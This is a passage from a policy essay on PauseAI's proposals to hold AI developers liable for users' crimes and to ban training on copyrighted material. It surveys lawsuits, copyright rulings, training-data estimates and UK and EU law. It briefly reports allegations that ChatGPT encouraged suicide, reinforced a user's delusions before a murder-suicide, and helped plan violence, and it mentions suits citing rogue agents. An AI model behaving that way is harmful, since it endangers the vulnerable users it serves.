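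The bill is more detailed than PauseAI's sentence but less clear about whether developers are liable for what users do with their models. It does not rule out the defence that a user's crime broke the chain of causation. The institute's example of a catastrophe is a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon. A developer sued over such an attack would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths, and the bill applies only to harm "caused by" a model. A court might well reject that argument, given the bill's purpose, but one more clause would have ruled it out.

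A companion bill on product liability (Future of Life Institute, 2026) would cover smaller harms. It would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model unless somebody else substantially and unforeseeably altered it. Victims would have to prove that the model was defective, which is easier than proving what a company's engineers should have done but harder than meeting the requirements of strict liability. In 2024, the institute's *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* suggested another middle course, in which courts would presume negligence for advanced systems below the top tier unless the developer disproved it. That would help the pensioner most, because the company holds the records needed to settle the question.

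OpenAI, by contrast, has supported a bill that would limit developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes the Illinois bill, SB 3444, which has a very similar definition of disaster, set at 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. The bill would shield developers from liability for such harms if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports.

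### The law in late 2026

No US plaintiff has yet won a judgment holding an AI developer liable for a user's crime, but several are trying. The widow of a man killed at Florida State University is suing OpenAI in federal court. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's defence that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment. If its chatbot's answers count as protected speech, a statute that followed PauseAI's wording would face the same objection.

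The rulings so far are mostly procedural. In February, a California judge grouped several private suits over ChatGPT into one proceeding in San Francisco. In April, a federal judge let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg continue its case. Soelberg killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that a parallel case in state court barred this one. The ruling leaves the question of responsibility open.

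State governments sued later than the private plaintiffs. Florida sued in June, with claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. Texas followed, and California, whose attorney general is a Democrat, sued on 16 November.

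Most of these states rely mainly on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was encouraging suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. This approach lets the states focus on what OpenAI told the public, without tracing each death back to a design decision. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the October suits also cite rogue agents, and that Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests agents.

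California's suit is the closest to PauseAI's concerns. The state claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and it asks a judge to change the company's practices and take away the resulting profits. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published independent reports. If California wins, the court could order OpenAI to change how it trains and tests its models, which an award of damages to a pensioner would not do.

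In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It still required fault, so it was milder than strict liability. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

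The EU's revised Product Liability Directive remains in place. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defects without proof of fault, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what they owe the victim. But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as the defrauded pensioner's.

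### Objections to developer liability

Developers cannot foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose tool. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), compares developers to the makers of web browsers and calculators, and argues that governments should regulate dangerous uses instead. Alliance for the Future's *The Wrong Fix* similarly objects to New York's RAISE Act, comparing it to holding Ford responsible for every criminal who misuses a car.

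Negligence law already accommodates this, because it only requires a company to guard against dangers it could reasonably foresee. Strict liability does not, but the Institute for Law & AI defends it by arguing that a developer whose system does more good than harm should be able to pay for the harm and still make money. But a company captures only part of the good its product does, while full liability would charge it for all of the harm, so some worthwhile systems would not be built. That loss is easier to defend for a system that might kill millions than for a calculator, where it would be serious.

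Howard also worries that only big companies with large legal teams could bear the legal risk. PauseAI's sentence is open to this objection because it applies to every "model creator", including a student who publishes a small model. The institute's bill mostly avoids the objection through its 10^26 threshold. But it would make a frontier developer that publishes its model's weights (the parameters, which anyone can then download and run) liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Developers cannot recall published weights or monitor their use, so many would probably stop publishing them, which PauseAI might welcome.

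Liability is harder to apply to foreign open models. If an American company hosted a Chinese model that caused a catastrophe, the institute's bill would exempt the host and leave the victims to pursue the Chinese developer. The LessWrong proposal would make the host pay, which is more practical when the developer is out of reach. But the host may have had no part in making the model dangerous, and someone running it at home would have little money to compensate victims.

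A more basic objection is that courts usually act after harm has occurred, and none would remain after human extinction. The threat of damages can deter a company in advance, as the $2 billion example shows, but only to the extent that the company expects to survive to pay them. Courts can sometimes step in earlier. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked while the victim's case continued. But a lawsuit to stop a future superintelligence would lack the identifiable victim and specific danger present in that case.

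Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung conclude that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly makes developers bear the risks they impose on others. PauseAI's programme fits the first view better, because PauseAI wants an agency to approve training runs in advance. With such an agency, it would not need to wait for a lawsuit.

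Liability may also not slow developers down, although PauseAI lists it among measures that do. Suppose releasing a model would earn $5 billion but carry a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster. A company that could pay the full damages would expect to lose $10 billion, so it would delay until it had cut the risk below 0.5%. A company with $100 billion could lose no more than that, so it would expect to lose $1 billion and would release immediately. Liability therefore causes delay when companies have enough to lose and think the danger is real. Otherwise they may only add filters and monitoring, which make a release safer while training continues at the same speed.

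PauseAI's focus on users' crimes weakens the effect further. A company that trains a model and keeps it for its own research has no outside users who could commit crimes with it. The company could use that model to build the next one, and this liability would give it no reason to wait.

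## Banning training on copyrighted material

A ban on training on copyrighted material would affect even a company that never releases its models, which liability for users' crimes would not. The strength of PauseAI's three reasons for the ban (copyright, inequality and slower progress towards superintelligence) depends on what the ban would cover, which PauseAI does not specify.

### A literal ban or a permission rule

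Copyright begins automatically when somebody writes something original, whether a novel or a forum post, and usually lasts for decades after the author's death. Giving others permission to use a work does not end its copyright. A newspaper that licenses its archive to OpenAI still owns the copyright in that archive, and Wikipedia's volunteer writers still own the copyright in their text, even though they let anyone reuse it on certain conditions.

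Taken literally, PauseAI's wording would ban training on licensed archives, Wikipedia, nearly all open-source code and even text that a developer paid its own staff to write. Developers could use little besides public-domain material, which in the US includes books published before 1931, federal documents and court opinions.

PauseAI more likely means to ban only training without permission, since licensed use creates no copyright problem. But developers could then still train on any work they could afford to license. A ban on all training on copyrighted material would better address PauseAI's concern about superintelligence, because it would slow developers more. It would address the copyright concern less well, because authors could no longer sell training rights and would be worse off than under a permission rule.

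American copyright requires a human author, so developers could train on text written by AI models even under a literal ban on using copyrighted material. British law has protected some works without a human author since 1988, so the same ban might exclude AI-written text there. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes removing that protection, which would have the side effect of letting developers train on such text in Britain too.

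### What a developer would lose

Under a permission rule, a developer would lose most news, recent books, journal articles and ordinary web pages unless it bought licences. It would keep public-domain and openly licensed text. The Common Pile, which Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues released in June 2025, tests how much usable text that leaves. They collected eight terabytes from 30 sources, including patents, research papers and code. Filtering for quality left about a quarter of it.

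The team trained two models of seven billion parameters, one on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other on two trillion. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of less restricted text. The team's models did well on tests of knowledge and coding but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, perhaps because patents and papers seldom describe everyday life. Alibaba's Qwen3, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, was clearly better. Small models trained on open data are therefore about two years behind, although some of the gap is due to Alibaba's much larger training run.

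This result does not automatically extend to frontier models. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the larger Common Pile run used 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of PauseAI's 10^25 threshold. At a commonly used ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run at the threshold would need about 5.8 trillion tokens, and the filtered Common Pile has perhaps 500 billion. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that developers can repeat text about four times with little loss of performance. That would provide the equivalent of two trillion tokens, about a third of what the run needs. A developer would have to find more open text, buy text or generate it.

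A larger but looser test followed in September 2025, when Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus. Its bigger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The developers left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and the model still came close to other open models of its size on general knowledge. Most of the remaining web pages were copyrighted, so Apertus is better evidence for the effect of respecting opt-outs than for the effect of PauseAI's ban. In an earlier experiment with much smaller models, some of the same researchers found that respecting opt-outs barely reduced general knowledge, but removing major publishers hurt performance in biomedicine.

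Developers can also replace some of the missing text. They can have a model attempt thousands of mathematics or programming problems, check the answers by computer and train it on the successful attempts. This requires a capable model to start with but few new documents. A ban would therefore probably damage a model's knowledge of medicine or recent fiction more than its skill at programming, which matters more for building the next model. If so, the ban is poorly targeted at preventing superintelligence, even where it reduces capability.

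### Checking the data

A regulator cannot get a list of training sources from a model's parameters. It could require developers to keep the training data and a log of each run, then compare a sample of the data with licences. It could also prompt the model with the opening of a protected work and check whether the model continues it word for word. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German court found that a model had retained song lyrics, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). But models reproduce mainly text that appeared many times in their training data, so a model's failure to reproduce a work would not prove that the developer had obeyed the rule.

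A proposal from PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, would discourage cheating. If a company did not meet transparency requirements, courts would presume that it had trained its commercial system on protected material. This would work less well against a company that disclosed a false list of its training data, so inspectors would still need access to the data itself.

PauseAI's wording covers training, so existing models could stay on sale. Their owners could also use them to write training text for new models, passing on much of what the old ones had learned from copyrighted books. New companies without such models would be at a disadvantage unless they used someone else's. A legislature could prevent this by requiring developers to delete old models. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered a deletion of this kind in 2021, for facial recognition software that the photo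 app Everalbum had built from its users' pictures. Deleting every leading language model would be far more drastic than what PauseAI describes.

### The American cases

US law lets people use copyrighted works without permission if the use is fair. Judges weigh factors including whether the use is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose or character, and whether it harms the market for the original. Copyright owners and others had brought nearly 200 lawsuits against AI companies by September 2026, and very few had ended.

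In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) welcomed the distinction as nuanced. Alsup also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying and scanning printed books. On that view, a developer only has to buy a second-hand copy of a book to train on it, and the author gets nothing from that sale.

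Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. The settlement penalized Anthropic for how it had acquired the books but did not take Claude off the market.

Judge Vince Chhabria reached a similar result for different reasons in *Kadrey v. Meta* on 25 June 2025, after thirteen authors sued over the training of Llama. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm, but they had offered no evidence of it. Other authors with better evidence could still win. Their likely argument is "market dilution", the theory that large numbers of machine-written books will reduce sales of human-written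 ones even without copying them.

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training found for the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that Ross Intelligence, a defunct start-up, had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using its summaries of legal points to train a rival search tool. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* quotes the court as calling the use "minimally transformative at best". Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argues that the ruling is a warning to chatbot makers. However, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

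If later courts follow these rulings, fair use will tend to protect the general models PauseAI fears most but not the narrow tools it wants to leave alone. Ross lost because its tool, which found passages in court opinions, did much the same job as the material it had copied. Anthropic's and Meta's use looked more transformative because their models can do thousands of other things.

The biggest pending case is *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, in which publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court had not yet ruled on fair use in early November. US law sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work that qualifies, so a complete victory for the publishers could bring at least $8.1 billion in damages. The court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work, which would sharply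 reduce that sum. Even so, a loss for OpenAI would bring the US closer to requiring permission for training than anything Congress has done.

The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI in arguing that fair use applies to training LLMs. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs* quotes the department's warning that rules making it much harder to develop AI in America "threaten national security". The department thus agrees with PauseAI that copyright could slow American developers, but it does not share PauseAI's wish to slow them. The US Copyright Office was more sympathetic to authors in May 2025, when it doubted that fair use would cover all training. Potter Clarkson's *Should AI developers be free to train their models* notes that the government dismissed the office's director soon afterwards.

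### Europe's opt-out

EU law allows more than a rule requiring the owner's permission would. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. Owners find it hard to reserve this right for copies that other people have posted.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training content and have a policy for respecting copyright holders' opt-outs. The Act's preamble says the policy should apply wherever the training takes place. A copyright ban would need a similar rule to stop companies training abroad and selling at home.

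### Britain, where the minister says training is already illegal

In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back the Artificial Superintelligence Bill introduced by Alex Sobel. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, then said at the Labour Party conference that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the power and data centres, and that copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model".

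Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, asked lawyers about Narayan's claim. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Developers can lawfully train on their own material or on works they have licensed. Copyright owners can sue developers who copy without permission, but the developers are unlikely to have committed a crime. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing knew of no leading British case on the question.

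In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted that there was no evidence Stability had trained its image generator in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's claim that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures. That ruling is under appeal.

Narayan's other obstacle, data-centre capacity, is even weaker. He put Britain's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts, while his own department had estimated 1.6 in autumn 2024. A 90-day training run at PauseAI's threshold would draw about 0.2% of the department's figure, so power alone would not prevent one, although most of those data centres do other work.

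Commercial developers generally need permission to copy protected works in Britain, so the country already has something close to a permission rule. In December 2024 the government proposed replacing it with an opt-out like the EU's. Most respondents to the consultation rejected the idea, and in March 2026 the government said an opt-out was no longer its preferred option. The government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Impact Assessment* calls existing law "a significant constraint" on training competitive general-purpose models in Britain.

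British copyright law seems to have moved AI training abroad without slowing it. Onward, a think tank that wants looser rules, says that none of the most prominent language models is trained in Britain and that even London-based Stability AI trains abroad. People in Britain can still use ChatGPT and Claude. It is unclear how much of this is due to copyright, because American companies also have capital and chips at home. The British government is unsure how much investment a change in the law would attract.

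A permission rule in the US would be harder to escape, since most of the leading companies already have their staff and data centres there. They could still rent chips in Japan or Singapore, which both have broad exceptions for this kind of copying, and Chinese developers would not have to move their training. Finding enough chips abroad might take a large developer months, but its training would then continue at the old speed.

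### Who would pay, and who would gain

PauseAI does not explain how the ban would slow growing inequality. One argument is that AI companies use writers' work to build products that take the writers' income. The law firm Mills & Reeve quotes a judge's warning that such models often "dramatically undermine the market for those works". Requiring permission would return some of that income, but $3,000 for a book, often shared with a publisher, would not replace a career's earnings. Most people who might lose work to AI, such as drivers or call-centre staff, own no copyrights that a developer would pay much for.

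The Justice Department argues, on the contrary, that licensing fees would give the market to the largest technology companies and the proceeds to old media groups. The likely cost supports the first claim. A book of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens of books at the Anthropic settlement price would cost about $23 billion. Licences should be cheaper than a settlement for piracy, and web pages cheaper than books, but a start-up would struggle to pay even a tenth of that sum. The law firm Proskauer adds that assembling rights to hundreds of billions of tokens from across the web is unworkable. Collective licences, like those that let radio stations play music, would reduce the paperwork, but rich companies would still be better able to afford the fees.

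A literal ban would avoid unequal fees because nobody could buy an exemption. It would also outlaw many harmless systems, because PauseAI's copyright proposal lacks the exemption for narrow AI that its proposed treaty includes. A small program trained on modern medical textbooks would be illegal, while a huge general model trained on old books and machine-written text could be legal.

Sammet and Wale, in a paper for an AI governance hackathon, propose a tax that targets size more directly. It would rise with both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, whoever owned the data. In their example, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 45 terabytes of text would owe $1 billion, about 200 times what the training cost. At the same rate, a medical program with ten million parameters and ten gigabytes of data would owe about $13. The tax could not cover models already trained,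 which Sammet and Wale admit would favour the owners of those models. But it serves PauseAI's aim more precisely than a copyright ban, because how dangerous a model is does not depend on whether its training text is copyrighted.

### An alliance with artists and publishers

The best argument for the copyright ban may be political. Creative workers are numerous and organised, and they have already had some success. Computer Weekly's *UK copyright law unfit for protecting creative workers from AI* describes the backlash against Britain's opt-out plan, which the government later dropped as its preferred policy. Campaigners for a superintelligence ban have not persuaded the same government. Sammet and Wale expect that linking a data tax to artists' complaints would broaden its support.

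Many artists and publishers want payment, while PauseAI wants to delay AI development. By the time the Anthropic settlement won final approval, authors and publishers had filed claims for about 91% of the books it covered. The UK government reports a growing market in AI licences. A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer has a financial interest in that developer's continued training, and a literal ban would end the deal. An alliance between PauseAI and rights holders would be most stable if it sought rules that both can use, such as compulsory disclosure of training data, which more than 90% of respondents to the British consultation supported.
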